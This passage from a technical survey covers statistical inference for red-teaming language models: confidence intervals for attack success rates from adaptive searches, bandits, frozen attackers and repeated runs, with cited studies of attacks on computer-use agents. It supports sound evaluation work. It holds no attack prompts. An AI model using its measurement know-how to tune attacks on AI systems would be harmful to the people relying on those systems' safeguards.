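| Linear, 5 parameters | 95.7% | 93.7% | 87.4% |
| Linear, 200 parameters | 94.8% | 93.0% | 88.1% |
| Logistic, 5 parameters | 95.0% | 90.1% | 91.5% |
| Logistic, 200 parameters | 94.5% | 90.5% | 92.1% |

Across all the settings tested, including correlated inputs and other numbers of blocks, the plug-in intervals had 94 to 96 percent coverage. The batch-means intervals had 90 to 94 percent coverage in linear regression and 88 to 91 percent in logistic regression. An interval with 90 percent coverage misses the true value 10 percent of the time, twice the 5 percent expected of a 95 percent interval.

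Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The average state may still be off-center after 100,000 steps, and the batch-means estimate converges more slowly than the plug-in estimate, especially in logistic regression. The last column of the table suggests that the variance estimate is only part of the problem. In linear regression, intervals with the correct limiting variance had lower coverage than those from either estimator, so the average must have been further from the optimum than the limit theorem predicts. With five parameters, the plug-in intervals were about 20 percent longer than the theoretical ones, which helped them reach 95 percent coverage.

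Zhu and Dong looked at shorter runs. They used a logistic regression with three parameters and counted how often a joint confidence region contained all three true values.

| Coverage of nominal 95% regions | 10 blocks | 20 blocks | 30 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 91% | 81% | 73% | 62% |
| 40,000 steps | 93% | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| 100,000 steps | 93% | 93% | 91% | 88% |

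Dividing a short run into many blocks works worse than dividing it into few, because the short blocks are still strongly correlated. Zhu and Dong recommend 20 to 40 blocks for problems with fewer than ten parameters, but these results support that advice only for long runs. An evaluator with 10,000 steps would do better with ten blocks.

They also compared four methods on a logistic regression with 20 parameters, measuring coverage for each parameter's interval separately. Coverage for their own method with 30 blocks was 90 percent after 100,000 steps and 95 percent after a million. Over the same range, coverage rose from 84 to 87 percent for Chen and colleagues' batch means, from 46 to 65 percent for HiGrad, which splits one run into branches, and from 37 to 58 percent for 30 separate runs that shared the same total budget. Chen and colleagues had found about 90 percent for batch means in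 a similar test with 100,000 steps, so coverage seems to depend on the set-up as well as the method.

The separate runs did badly because each had only about 3,300 steps and still had much of its starting error. If all runs converge to the same optimum, one long run locates it better than many short ones. But no estimate of V from one run includes the variation between runs that converge to different points.

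Joint coverage falls much faster than coverage for single parameters. In the same test with 20 parameters and 100,000 steps, Zhu and Dong's joint region contained all the true values 64 percent of the time, and the one based on Chen and colleagues' intervals did so 54 percent of the time. Joint coverage matters when an evaluator wants to make a claim about an attacker's whole state rather than one of its settings.

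All these simulations are also easier than red-teaming. Each problem has a single optimum, each step uses a new, independent data point, and the program can calculate the exact gradient for that point.

### How quickly does the average become normal?

Theory helps to explain why coverage falls short even when V is known. The normal-approximation error is the largest gap, over all thresholds x, between the true probability that √n(θ̄ₙ − θ*) lies below x and the probability that the normal limit assigns. For an evaluator who knows V, this equals the largest coverage error of a one-sided interval at any confidence level. For smooth problems with one optimum, its order is

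n^(1/2−α) + n^(α−1).

The n^(1/2−α) part is the error of the straight-line approximation, which shifts the average when the peak is lopsided. The n^(α−1) part arises because θ̄ₙ varies slightly more in a finite run than V predicts. Because the steps keep shrinking, an error fades more slowly than it would with constant steps and contributes slightly more to the average. In the formality search, this adds only about 6 percent to the variance at 10,000 steps.

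A larger α reduces the shift but increases the excess variance. The best compromise is α = 3/4, where both parts shrink like n^(−1/4).

In *Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2026) proved in November that this rate can't be improved in general. Their example minimises the one-parameter function x²/2 + (x − sin x)/2, whose curvature, 1 + ½ sin x, is slightly greater on one side of the optimum than on the other. The search even starts exactly at the optimum. With α = 3/4, the leading terms of their lower bound come to about 0.27 n^(−1/4), or 2.7 percentage points after 10,000 steps.

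Their formula also shows a tradeoff in choosing the step size. An α just above 1/2 gives the best rates for batch means and the de-biased estimator, and Chen and colleagues used 0.501 in their simulations. But with α = 0.501, the shift from a lopsided peak shrinks like n^(−0.001), so halving it would take a run 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long. In Belomestny and colleagues' example, the corresponding term is about 1.5 percentage points and would stay near that size in any feasible run. Linear regression has no such shift because its expected update is exactly linear.

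Dependence between successive observations does not necessarily make the rate worse. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *Gaussian Approximation in Wasserstein-p*, study observations from a Markov chain in which the influence of the starting point fades quickly. They also find a best rate of n^(−1/4) at α = 3/4, though they use a different measure of error, based on how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

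### The cost of not knowing the variance

If the normal-approximation error shrinks like n^(−1/4), reducing it to ε takes on the order of ε^(−4) steps. Belomestny and colleagues show that it takes at least on the order of ε^(−6) steps if the evaluator also wants the average relative error of V̂ to be at most ε and has only the states and step sizes from one run.

As a search converges, its states give less information about the curvature. The curvature affects the states only through the pull towards the optimum, which is A times the distance from θ*. Near the optimum that distance is small, so the pull is too small to distinguish from the noise.

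Belomestny and colleagues make this precise with a family of parabolas of unknown curvature h between 1 and 1.5. Each step provides information about h in proportion to the average squared distance from the optimum, which shrinks like the step size. Over a whole run, the information grows only like n^(1−α), compared with n for estimating a mean from independent draws. Two curvatures that differ by about n^(−(1−α)/2) produce such similar paths that no test can reliably tell them apart. Their limiting variances, 1/h², differ by a similar amount, so no variance estimator can have an error of smaller order than n^(−(1−α)/2) for every h in the family.

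By the same calculation, an unbiased estimate of the curvature from the states alone in the formality search has a standard error of at least about 0.6 after 10,000 steps and at least 0.25 after a million, even if the evaluator knows θ*. The true curvature is 2, and the width of the interval is inversely proportional to the curvature.

The de-biased estimator of Wei and colleagues matches this limit up to a factor of √(log n), so another method of the same kind could improve on it only slightly. The plug-in estimator can do better because it measures the curvature directly, which requires extra queries when the search receives only verdicts.

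When the variance is unknown, the best compromise moves to α = 2/3. The shift from a lopsided peak and the minimum error in V̂ then both shrink like n^(−1/6), so reaching error ε takes on the order of ε^(−6) steps. Belomestny and colleagues require two quantities to be accurate for every problem in their class. They don't prove that every confidence interval needs this many steps to reach a given coverage, and methods that cancel V don't need an accurate V̂ at all. Their result does rule out getting both quantities accurate from a single path in only about ε^(−4) steps.

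### Linear problems are faster

When the expected update is exactly linear, a lopsided peak doesn't shift the average. Butyrin, Moulines and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian approximation for Polyak–Ruppert averaged linear stochastic approximation*, prove that the error is then of order n^(α−1). It is smallest at α = 1/2, where it shrinks like n^(−1/2), the usual rate for averages of independent draws. Earlier proofs for such problems had reached only n^(−1/4) and then n^(−1/3). Butyrin and colleagues also prove that the new rate can't be improved.

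They show that a bootstrap with random weights also achieves the n^(−1/2) rate for any fixed α with 1/2 ≤ α < 1. It approximates the variance of the finite run directly instead of estimating the limit V, which avoids the n^(α−1) part of the error.

Few red-team searches are linear in this sense. The danger-score search from the earlier example is linear if the expected score is 0.2 + 0.5θ and the noise has the same distribution at every θ, but a language model whose weights change during training is not.

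### Comparing these counts with red-team budgets

The table gives the bare powers of ε, leaving out the constants that multiply them.

| Largest error ε | Linear, V known: ε^(−2) | Curved, V known: ε^(−4) | Curved, V estimated from the states: ε^(−6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.05 | 400 | 160,000 | 64 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion |

Many red-team searches run for far fewer steps than most of these numbers. Huang and colleagues' GCG token searches took 500 steps, and the bandit runs in CART ended by 285 cases. The relevant count is how many times the attacker state changes, which can be far smaller than the number of prompts. The financial-services loop sent up to 2,400 attempts but updated its attacker only 50 times. Larger batches make each update less noisy but don't give the search more steps in which to converge.

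The missing constants can greatly change the number of steps needed. In Belomestny and colleagues' one-parameter example, the leading terms fall to 5 percentage points after about 880 steps, not 160,000. That example is unusually favorable, since the search starts at the optimum and the curvature stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The powers are more reliable for predicting how the number of steps grows than for predicting the number itself. Halving the error takes 16 times as many steps with the power of four and 64 times as many with the power of six.

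The shortest searches would have too few blocks for these rates to matter. Chen and colleagues' rule gives about five blocks for 500 steps and fewer than three for 50. If a 50-step search were split into three equal blocks, Zhu and Dong's method would use a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96. Each block would contain about 17 states, too few to expect the block averages to be independent or close to normal.

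## Do these methods give a valid interval for the failure rate itself?

The averaging and batch-means methods of Chen and colleagues give an interval for θ*, the attacker's best setting, but do not directly give one for the failure rate. A safety report needs g(θ*), the rate at which the target fails when the attacker uses that setting. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat attack success rates as estimates of how safe a system is or how well an attack works. A setting such as the attacker's ideal formality measures neither.

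Suppose the formality search runs against two targets. The first has the failure curve from before, 0.60 − (θ − 0.7)², and the second has 0.40 − (θ − 0.7)². The curves have the same slope everywhere, so both searches move toward 0.7. The noise is also nearly the same (S is 12.1 for the first target and 11.9 for the second). After 10,000 steps, the interval for the best formality is θ̄ₙ ± 0.034 for both targets, although one fails 60 percent of the time at its peak and the other 40 percent. The evaluator has to estimate the peak failure rate from the verdicts, because the slopes contain no information about it.

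### Splitting the error in two

Let p̂ be the share of failures among n verdicts, each on a prompt that the current attacker state produced. Its distance from the limiting rate is

p̂ − g(θ*) = (1/n) Σₜ (Yₜ − pₜ) − (1/n) Σₜ (g(θ*) − pₜ).

The first sum consists of martingale differences. As the search converges, pₜ approaches g(θ*), so the variance of each error approaches g(θ*)(1 − g(θ*)). By the central limit theorem for martingale differences, √n times the first average is close to normal with that variance, which is also what the ordinary binomial interval assumes.

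The second average is the shortfall, the amount by which the failure probability was lower, on average, because the attacker had not yet reached its best setting. At a smooth peak inside the allowed range the slope is zero, so close to it

g(θ*) − g(θ) ≈ (A/2)(θ − θ*)².

With steps proportional to t^(−α), the squared distance at step t averages about C t^(−α) for some constant C. The average shortfall over the run is then about

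(A C/2) × n^(−α)/(1 − α).

Multiplying this by √n gives a term of order n^(1/2−α), which goes to zero if α is above 1/2. The ordinary Wald or Wilson interval then has the right coverage for g(θ*) in the limit, without batch means or an estimate of the curvature. Being some distance from the attacker's best setting lowers the failure rate only slightly, because the rate falls with the square of that distance.

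Mokkadem and Pelletier (2007), in *A companion for the Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Blum stochastic approximation algorithm*, proved a closely related result. As far as they knew, nobody had considered how to estimate a peak's height during the search that locates it. Their method takes extra measurements at the current state and averages them. In their setting, the error in the height shrinks like 1/√n, while the error in the location shrinks like n^(−1/3), which is slower. They assume the noise has the same variance at every point, which isn't true of verdicts of 0 and 1, but the derivation above only needs the variance to converge.

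For the interval to be valid, the search must converge to θ*, and g(θ*) must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The evaluator must fix n in advance and count every attempt, including early failures to break the target. The peak can be a flat ridge if the search approaches it quickly enough, because every point on the ridge has the same failure rate. A ridge rules out an interval for θ*, so in this respect the failure rate is easier to estimate than θ*.

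### How long does the shortfall matter?

Suppose g(θ) = 0.30 − 0.5(θ − θ*)² and the mean squared distance from θ* at step t is t^(−α). (This can't hold for the first step or two, where it would make the failure rate negative, but they hardly affect a long run.) The average shortfall is

(0.5/n) × (1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + … + n^(−α)).

For α = 0.75 and n = 1,000, the sum is 19.1 and the shortfall is 0.0095. The standard error is √(0.21/1000) = 0.0145, so the recorded rate is centered 0.66 standard errors too low. A nominal 95 percent interval then has coverage of

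Φ(1.96 − 0.66) − Φ(−1.96 − 0.66) = 0.90.

The same calculation for other values, treating the shortfall as fixed at its average and the variance as known, gives this table.

| Coverage of the plain 95% interval for the limiting rate | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.501 | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| α = 0.6 | 74% | 81% | 86% |
| α = 0.75 | 90% | 93% | 94% |

With α = 0.501 the interval is valid in the limit, but the shortfall, measured in standard errors, shrinks only like n^(−0.001), so no feasible run is long enough to get near that limit. Values of α close to 1/2 suit batch means, but an evaluator who wants the failure rate should choose a larger one.

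The intervals also err low more often than high. With α = 0.75 and n = 1,000, about 9.6 percent of intervals lie entirely below the true rate and 0.4 percent lie entirely above it. So an interval that misses usually makes the target look safer than it is.

Discarding the first half of the run raises coverage much closer to 95 percent, provided the evaluator decides to do so before seeing the results. With α = 0.501, coverage rises to about 85 percent at both 1,000 and 100,000 steps. With α = 0.75, it reaches almost 95 percent at 1,000 steps. But discarding half the run also makes the interval about 41 percent wider.

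### Attempts that don't come from the current attacker

The formality search breaks one of the conditions. It tests prompts only at 0.1 above and 0.1 below its current formality, so even when it is exactly at the peak, those prompts fail at a rate of 0.59 instead of 0.60. Changes in the current formality lower the rate by another 0.003 on average over 10,000 steps, so the recorded rate is centered on about 0.587. With 20,000 verdicts the standard error is 0.0035, and the interval contains 0.60 in only about 4 percent of runs. A longer run would make this worse, because the interval would narrow while the error of 0.01 from testing above and below the current formality stayed the same.

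The remedy is to send one extra attempt per step at exactly the current formality and compute the interval from only these extra attempts. After 10,000 steps, coverage would be about 91 percent. Mokkadem and Pelletier also analyse taking the extra measurements at the running average θ̄ₜ, which is usually closer to the peak. In the formality search, measuring there would reduce the shortfall after a million steps from about 0.00019 to 0.00004.

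Shrinking the gap between test points also reduces the error, but it makes the slope measurements noisier. If the gap shrinks at the best rate for locating the peak, and the evaluator estimates the height from the same test points, the error in the height shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/3). Halving that error then takes a run eight times as long, rather than four times.

Random exploration causes a similar problem. Suppose one style succeeds 30 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and a search uses the better one for 90 percent of its attempts and the other for the rest. The overall success rate settles at 28 percent, which is neither style's rate.

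Chen, Lu and Song (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Online Decision Making via Stochastic Gradient Descent*, handle this with separate theorems for the parameters and the rate. In their set-up, a user with certain features arrives at each step, and the algorithm chooses between two actions. In red-teaming, the features could describe the goal and the actions could be two attack styles. The algorithm fits a model of the success rates by stochastic approximation. It picks the action that looks better with probability 1 − ε/2 and the other with probability ε/2. To estimate the success rate V of the best rule, they count only the steps where the algorithm took the action that looked better, and divide each of those outcomes by 1 − ε/2. For outcomes of 0 and 1, the limiting variance is

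V/(1 − ε/2) − V².

With V = 0.3 and ε = 0.2, this variance is 0.243, compared with 0.21 without exploration, so the interval is about 8 percent wider. The evaluator estimates the variance from the same weighted outcomes and doesn't need batch means.

In Chen, Lu and Song's simulations, repeated 5,000 times, the step size affected the estimates of the parameters but hardly affected the estimate of V. With yes-or-no outcomes, the estimate of V also converged much faster than the parameter estimates did, partly because multiplying all the parameters by the same positive number doesn't change which action looks better. They used α = 0.501, the value that did badly in the table above. It probably did less harm here because their algorithm chooses actions with the averaged parameters, which are more accurate than the latest ones. They have to assume that the two actions are rarely almost equally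 good, since near ties make the algorithm choose wrongly more often.

### Bandits and their regret

For a bandit search, the shortfall is the regret divided by the number of attempts, n. The plain interval for the overall success rate is therefore valid for the best style's rate if the regret grows more slowly than √n. Suppose one style succeeds 30 percent of the time, another succeeds 10 percent of the time, and the search uses UCB1. In 10,000 attempts it tries the weaker style roughly 310 times, which lowers the overall rate by 0.6 percentage points and reduces coverage to about 73 percent. In a million attempts it tries the weaker style only about 650 times, and coverage is about 94 percent.

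Ties cause no problem here because every attempt then has the same chance of success, so the overall rate behaves like an ordinary binomial proportion. Only the rates for the separate styles need a stability condition like that of Halder and colleagues.

An evaluator might instead want the bandit's average success rate over many new runs of the same length. The ordinary interval can fail for this average because some runs find the best style early and others find it late. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, simulated 20,000 runs of 100 attempts for each of two algorithms, Thompson sampling and a rule that mixes in random choices. The three arms had mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. They found that for common bandit algorithms, assuming the standardised error of the average reward follows a t distribution can produce far too many false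 positives.

They solve this by estimating each arm's reward distribution, running the bandit many times in a simulator built from those estimates, and averaging the results. They then calculate how much this average would change if the estimates were slightly wrong. The method can handle any bandit that can run in the simulator.

It can be illustrated with the earlier search that starts with style B and switches to style C after its first hit. Suppose a separate data set has 100 attempts with each style, with success rates of 10 and 60 percent. Simulating 20-attempt runs gives an average success rate of 38 percent. If style B's true rate were one percentage point higher, this average would rise by about two points, mainly because the search would switch sooner. One extra point for style C would raise it by about 0.56 points. The standard errors of the two styles' rates are 3.0 and 4.9 points,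 so the standard error of the average is

√( (1.96 × 3.0)² + (0.56 × 4.9)² ) = 6.5 points.

Praharaj and colleagues prove that such intervals are valid in the limit, without requiring the bandit to be stable. But the method assumes that each arm's reward distribution stays the same. An attacking model that learns during the run would violate this assumption.

### Searches that keep moving

Many searches use a constant step size, so their states never converge. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that the fluctuations are proportional to the square root of the step size. The search can still settle into a steady state, in which the distribution of θₜ stops changing. The average verdict then estimates the steady-state failure rate, which is the average of g over the states the search keeps visiting. This rate is below the peak by an amount roughly proportional to the step size.

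With a constant step of 0.001, the formality search would have a steady-state variance of about 0.003, so attempts at the current formality would succeed 59.7 percent of the time. With a step of 0.002, the rate would be 59.4 percent. Doubling the step doubles the shortfall, so an evaluator could run both searches and calculate 2 × 59.7 − 59.4 = 60.0 percent. If the two runs are equally long, this estimate has about five times the variance of one run's success rate.

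Batch means are useful in the steady state if the evaluator applies them to the verdicts instead of the attacker states. Suppose a search moves back and forth between two families of prompts, which succeed 20 and 60 percent of the time, and switches with probability 0.02 at each step. It stays in a family for 50 steps on average. The steady-state success rate is 40 percent, and the ordinary formula uses a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. But successive verdicts tend to come from the same family. If the switches don't depend on the verdicts, the long-run variance is

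0.20 + 0.04 × (1 + 0.96)/(1 − 0.96) = 2.16.

The first term is the average variance of a verdict within a family, and the second is the variance between families, increased by the correlation over time. The correct interval is three times as wide as the ordinary one. With 10,000 verdicts in 20 blocks of 500, each block would typically include several visits to both families, so the spread of the block averages would reflect both sources of variation. In the formality search, the correlations would add only about 4 percent to the variance, so the ordinary interval would be nearly right for the steady-state rate.

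If the search switched families only once in 100,000 steps on average, about 90 percent of 10,000-step runs would stay in a single family. The block averages within each of those runs would be close together, and batch means would give the same narrow interval as the ordinary formula, around either 20 or 60 percent. The steady-state rate would still be 40 percent, so batch means don't solve the earlier problem of runs that settle on different families.

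*An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (2020) discusses estimating the steady-state mean and variance from one long run or from several parallel runs. Parallel runs can reveal peaks that one run misses. In the paper's experiments, different step sizes led to different means, so an evaluator who reports a steady-state rate has to report the step size with it.

### Several peaks

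Intervals are still possible when g has several separate peaks, but each is valid only for the peak its run reached. *Online Bootstrap Inference with Nonconvex Stochastic Gradient Descent Estimator* (Zhong, Kuffner and Lahiri, 2023) proves this for the parameter. The method is the bootstrap with reweighted copies of the search, except that it discards copies that end up far from the original. Among runs that converge to a particular optimum, about 95 percent of the intervals contain it.

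They also prove that the squared distance from that optimum shrinks like n^(−α), again counting only the runs that converge to it. The derivation above uses this rate, so the plain interval for the failure rate is also valid within each group of runs, if the other conditions hold.

Zhong and colleagues' proof restricts the step size, which is a problem for failure rates. If the surface has saddle points, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead upwards, the search has to escape from them, and α must be below 11/21 (about 0.524) even under the most favorable assumptions. In the example with a limiting rate of 30 percent, the plain interval with α = 0.52 has coverage of only about 56 percent after 100,000 steps. The restriction disappears if there are no saddle points, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that a better proof could relax it.

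They explain why reaching any peak can be enough. In a statistical model with peaks at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), a researcher can test whether the second parameter is zero at either peak. In some problems, all the peaks also have the same height. A safety evaluator can't assume this, because different searches may find families of prompts with very different success rates.

### Bounds on the highest rate

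Researchers in stochastic programming (optimisation with random data) have worked on confidence intervals for the best achievable value that do not assume the search has nearly converged. They usually minimise an objective rather than maximise it, so the signs below are reversed.

The recorded success rate minus a margin for the martingale errors is a lower confidence bound on the highest failure rate, whether or not the search converges, because the average failure probability of the attacker states tried can't exceed the highest. The upper bound also has to allow for how far that average may fall below the highest rate.

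In *Multistep stochastic mirror descent for risk-averse convex stochastic programs*, Guigues (2014) derives both ends of the interval from a single run, with guarantees that hold at every sample size. The method uses a constant step size chosen in advance. For the upper bound, the failure rate must be a concave (dome-shaped) function of the attacker's parameters. The evaluator must also know limits on the slope, the noise and the distance from the starting point to the farthest allowed parameter setting.

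The formality curve is concave, so we can calculate the interval the formulas would give. Suppose the search starts at 0.5, uses the required step size, and makes one extra attempt per step at the current formality. The slope is at most 1.2, a slope measurement is off by at most 6.2, and a verdict differs from its probability by at most 1. After 10,000 steps, the 95 percent interval would run from about 4 percentage points below the recorded rate to about 33 points above it, so a recorded rate of 59 percent would have an upper limit of about 92 percent. Reducing the upper margin to 3.3 points would take a million steps. The margin is this large because it must hold for every concave curve within those limits, including ones that the search climbs slowly.

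Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2016), in *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program*, use a fixed random sample instead of a step-by-step search. They find the setting that does best on the sample and use its average there to estimate the best value. If the problem is convex, meaning that the cost being minimized is bowl-shaped (or the quantity being maximized is dome-shaped), the sample size needed to estimate the best value to a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of parameters. They stress that convexity is crucial to this result. Finding a good setting can take a much larger sample. In some problems they construct, the best setting on the sample is far from optimal whenever the sample is no larger than the number of parameters. The intervals they tabulate are 2.1 to 8.1 times as wide as a theoretical minimum. They know of no general procedure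 for finding the constants that the formulas require.

Another kind of upper bound doesn't need a dome shape. *Scalable Two-Stage Stochastic Optimal Power Flow via Separable Approximation* (2025), a study of electricity networks, bounds the best value on one side by evaluating one solution and on the other by solving sampled versions of the problem. In red-teaming, the true rate of any chosen prompt is a lower bound on the highest rate. The best score on a random sample is, on average, at least the highest rate, for the same reason that the best of 200 prompts looked too good.

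In that example, the best prompt's score averaged 32 percent when every true rate was 10 percent. As an upper bound, 32 percent is correct but loose. With 2,000 trials per prompt instead of 20, the average best score would be about 12 percent. This approach works for a fixed list of prompts, because an evaluator can try them all, but fails for the set of all possible prompts, because the evaluator would have to find the best one for each sample. If the search misses it, the score may not be an upper bound.

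### Which searches meet the assumptions?

The table compares the main kinds of search with these conditions.

| Search | Interval for the best attacker state θ* | Interval for a failure rate from the search's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling from a fixed attacker | Nothing to estimate | Plain interval, if the trials are independent and share one distribution |
| Tuning a few numbers with shrinking steps | Averaging works at a smooth, isolated peak | Plain interval for the limiting rate, if α is well above 1/2 and the attempts use the current setting |
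| Bandit over fixed styles | Doesn't apply | Plain interval for the best style's rate, if regret is small compared with √n |
| Reinforcement learning on an attacking model | Convergence to one isolated point is unlikely | Batch means for a steady-state rate, if the attacker settles |
| Gradient-guided token search | Strings of tokens have no useful average | None in general, since the string may keep changing and the search may test each one only once |
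| Mutation and selection | A pool of prompts has no useful average | None in general, since selection drops failed attempts and runs can get stuck |

The first three rows cover the simplest attackers and are the most favorable cases. Of the other attackers, reinforcement learning is closest to the theory because it adjusts numerical parameters in small steps, but it has no steady state while the attacker is still improving.

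Suppose a loop like the financial-services one made 2,400 attempts in 50 rounds, and its success rate rose steadily from 5 to 30 percent over the first 25 rounds and then stayed there. The overall rate would be about 24 percent, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the plain interval would lie far below 30 percent. The batch-means interval would be wider because the early and late blocks differ, but it would still be centered on 24 percent.

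Even if a gradient-guided search converged, it might not converge to the highest failure rate. It minimizes a loss computed from the target's internals, and the string with the lowest loss isn't necessarily the one that the judge most often records as a failure.

No published red-teaming study seems to have calculated confidence intervals using Polyak-Ruppert averaging or batch means. One of the closest studies, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), addresses a different problem, in which attackers adjust how often they cause failures while an evaluator decides whether to certify the system. In one campaign of 40 episodes, the evaluator certified the system at trial 12, and 14 of the 19 recorded events came afterwards.

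*SIR* (2026), which describes a self-improving attacker that targets computer-use agents, reports Wilson intervals and calls them nominal. The attacker succeeded in 27 of 50 cases against Claude Opus 4.6 (interval 40.4 to 67.0 percent) and in 12 of 50 against Claude Opus 4.8 (interval 14.3 to 37.4 percent). If feedback from some cases shaped the attacks on others, the cases aren't independent, and the intervals may be too narrow.

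Its costs also suggest why methods that need thousands of updates are impractical for such agents. One round of feedback on 50 cases cost about $250 against Opus 4.8, so 1,000 rounds would cost about $250,000.

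## What can fresh trials and repeated runs establish?

An evaluator can get a valid confidence interval without waiting for a search to converge. The evaluator stops the search, fixes the prompt or attacker state it has reached, and measures how often this "frozen attacker" causes failures in new trials. This works for every kind of search, including token and mutation searches, and a few hundred attempts are often enough.

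### Freezing the attacker

Suppose a search ends with prompt x, and the evaluator sends x to the target n more times. The choice of x depended on earlier verdicts, but the new verdicts don't affect what the evaluator sends. Given the search history, each new trial fails with the same probability f(x), and the trials are independent if the target samples each response separately. These conditions are enough for a 95 percent Wilson interval computed from the new trials to contain f(x) about 95 percent of the time, whichever prompt the search picked. The same coverage therefore holds over all possible searches.

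If the evaluator freezes an attacker state θ instead, the attacker writes a new prompt for every trial, and the interval is for g(θ), the average failure rate of the prompts that this state produces. In both cases, the evaluator has to choose n in advance or use a method that allows stopping at any time. The evaluator also has to exclude trials from the search. Fresh trials don't correct the judge's systematic errors.

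The interval covers the failure rate of this one frozen attacker. Its lower end is also a valid lower bound on the worst-case rate, but its upper end is not an upper bound on that rate.

In the best-of-200 example, the winning prompt's observed failure rate averaged 32 percent, although its true rate was 10 percent. If the evaluator tries the winner 200 more times and sees 20 failures, the Wilson interval runs from 6.6 to 14.9 percent. These trials add only 5 percent to the search's 4,000 attempts.

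When the total number of attempts is fixed, using more of them for measurement leaves fewer for the search. Suppose the evaluator has 4,000 attempts, and ten of the 200 candidates have a true failure rate of 40 percent while the rest have a rate of 10 percent. The evaluator tries each candidate the same number of times, picks the one that failed most often (breaking ties at random), and uses the remaining attempts to measure its failure rate.

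| Search trials per candidate | Attempts left to measure the winner | Chance that the winner is one of the ten | Margin of error at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,000 | 81% | ±1.8 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 97% | ±2.1 points |
| 15 | 1,000 | over 99% | ±3.0 points |
| 19 | 200 | over 99% | ±6.8 points |

Here, 10 or 15 trials per candidate would be sensible. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurement trials, so the first few hundred reduce it far more than the last few hundred. With fewer than a few hundred measurement trials, the evaluator may find a strong prompt but be unable to show how strong it is.

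Retesting several finalists and reporting the best one brings back the selection problem on a smaller scale. With five finalists, dividing the 5 percent error allowance equally among them makes each interval only 31 percent wider, and the best finalist's interval can then be reported safely.

Fresh trials on the same goals also don't show how well an attack works on new goals. Measuring that requires sample splitting, in which the evaluator searches on one random set of goals and measures the frozen attacker on another.

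### Repeating the same prompt

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured how much success rates differ between attacks. They used GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. It wrote 384 different attacks, and they sent each one 50 times, word for word, for 19,200 trials. Many attacks had success rates near zero, but another group succeeded much more often.

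Freenor and colleagues ran each of 384 attacks 50 times. The mean of the 384 success rates estimates the chance that a new attack from the same generator succeeds on its first try. Trying each attack once would estimate the same quantity. They chose 384 attacks because 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384, which keeps the margin of error for this mean within 5 percentage points. They chose 50 repeats mainly to save computation, and found that more repeats hardly changed the estimates. For a single attack that succeeds half the time, 50 trials still leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on that attack's rate.

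The 19,200 trials aren't independent observations of the generator, because they repeat only 384 attacks. If half the attacks always succeeded and half never did, repeating them would add no information about the generator's mean, and the margin would stay at 5 points. Repeats do help distinguish strong attacks from lucky ones. When Freenor and colleagues used pairs of similar attacks with different success rates to improve the generator, pairs picked from repeated trials helped more than pairs picked from single trials.

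They made ten versions of the improved generator and kept the one with the highest mean. If all ten were equally good and each wrote 384 attacks, the highest mean could be about 4 points too high on average. To report the chosen version's rate, an evaluator should therefore measure it on newly written attacks.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. The shallow test sampled 3 responses per prompt at temperature 0, and the deep test sampled 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Two small models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in the shallow test. With 100 responses per prompt, they failed 19.5 and 7.8 percent of the time.

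Depth alone can't explain this contrast, because the expected average is the same with 3 responses per prompt as with 100. Part of it comes from the scoring, because a response that doesn't clearly refuse a harmful request loses half a point in the shallow test but counts as a full failure in the deep one. Gemma's deep results would score about 0.88 on the shallow scale. The remaining gap of 10 percentage points is about five standard errors for 270 independent responses, so the two tests probably differed in some other way too.

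Depth does change the share of prompts with no recorded failure, which was lower in the deep test for all four models. A prompt that fails 2 percent of the time has a 94 percent chance of showing no failures in 3 responses, but only a 13 percent chance in 100.

The comparison between the two models also depends on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. If only harmful content counts, the rates are 5.4 percent for Gemma and 1.3 percent for GPT-OSS, and the ratio rises from 2.5 to 4.2. Broadwater computed confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for the similarity of responses to the same prompt.

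### Runs as the unit

A frozen attacker from one run can't show what another run would have found. To learn that, the evaluator has to repeat the whole search from the beginning and treat each run's result as a single observation.

Take the search that settles on one of two families of prompts. Suppose an evaluator runs it ten times and measures each result on 1,000 fresh prompts. Five runs give 20 percent and five give 60 percent. The mean is 40 percent and the standard deviation of the ten results is 21 points. With the t multiplier for ten observations, the interval is

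40 ± 2.26 × 21/√10 = 40 ± 15 points.

Treating all 10,000 prompts as independent would give 40% plus or minus 1 percentage point. The wider interval is correct for the average over new runs.

Three runs would be too few here. There is a 25 percent chance that all three would settle on the same family, and the interval would then be narrow and centered near 20 or 60 percent. With ten runs, the chance that all of them would settle on the same family is 0.2 percent.

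More runs usually help more than more prompts per run. Let B be the variance between runs, W the average variance of a verdict within a run, and C the cost of one search, counted in measurement attempts. For a fixed total budget, the best number of measurement attempts per run is

m = √(C W / B).

In the example, B is 0.04 and W is 0.20. If a search uses 500 attempts, m is 50. A budget of 15,000 attempts allows 27 runs with 50 measurement attempts each, and the margin is about 8 percentage points. Using the same budget for ten runs with 1,000 measurement attempts each would give a margin of about 14 points.

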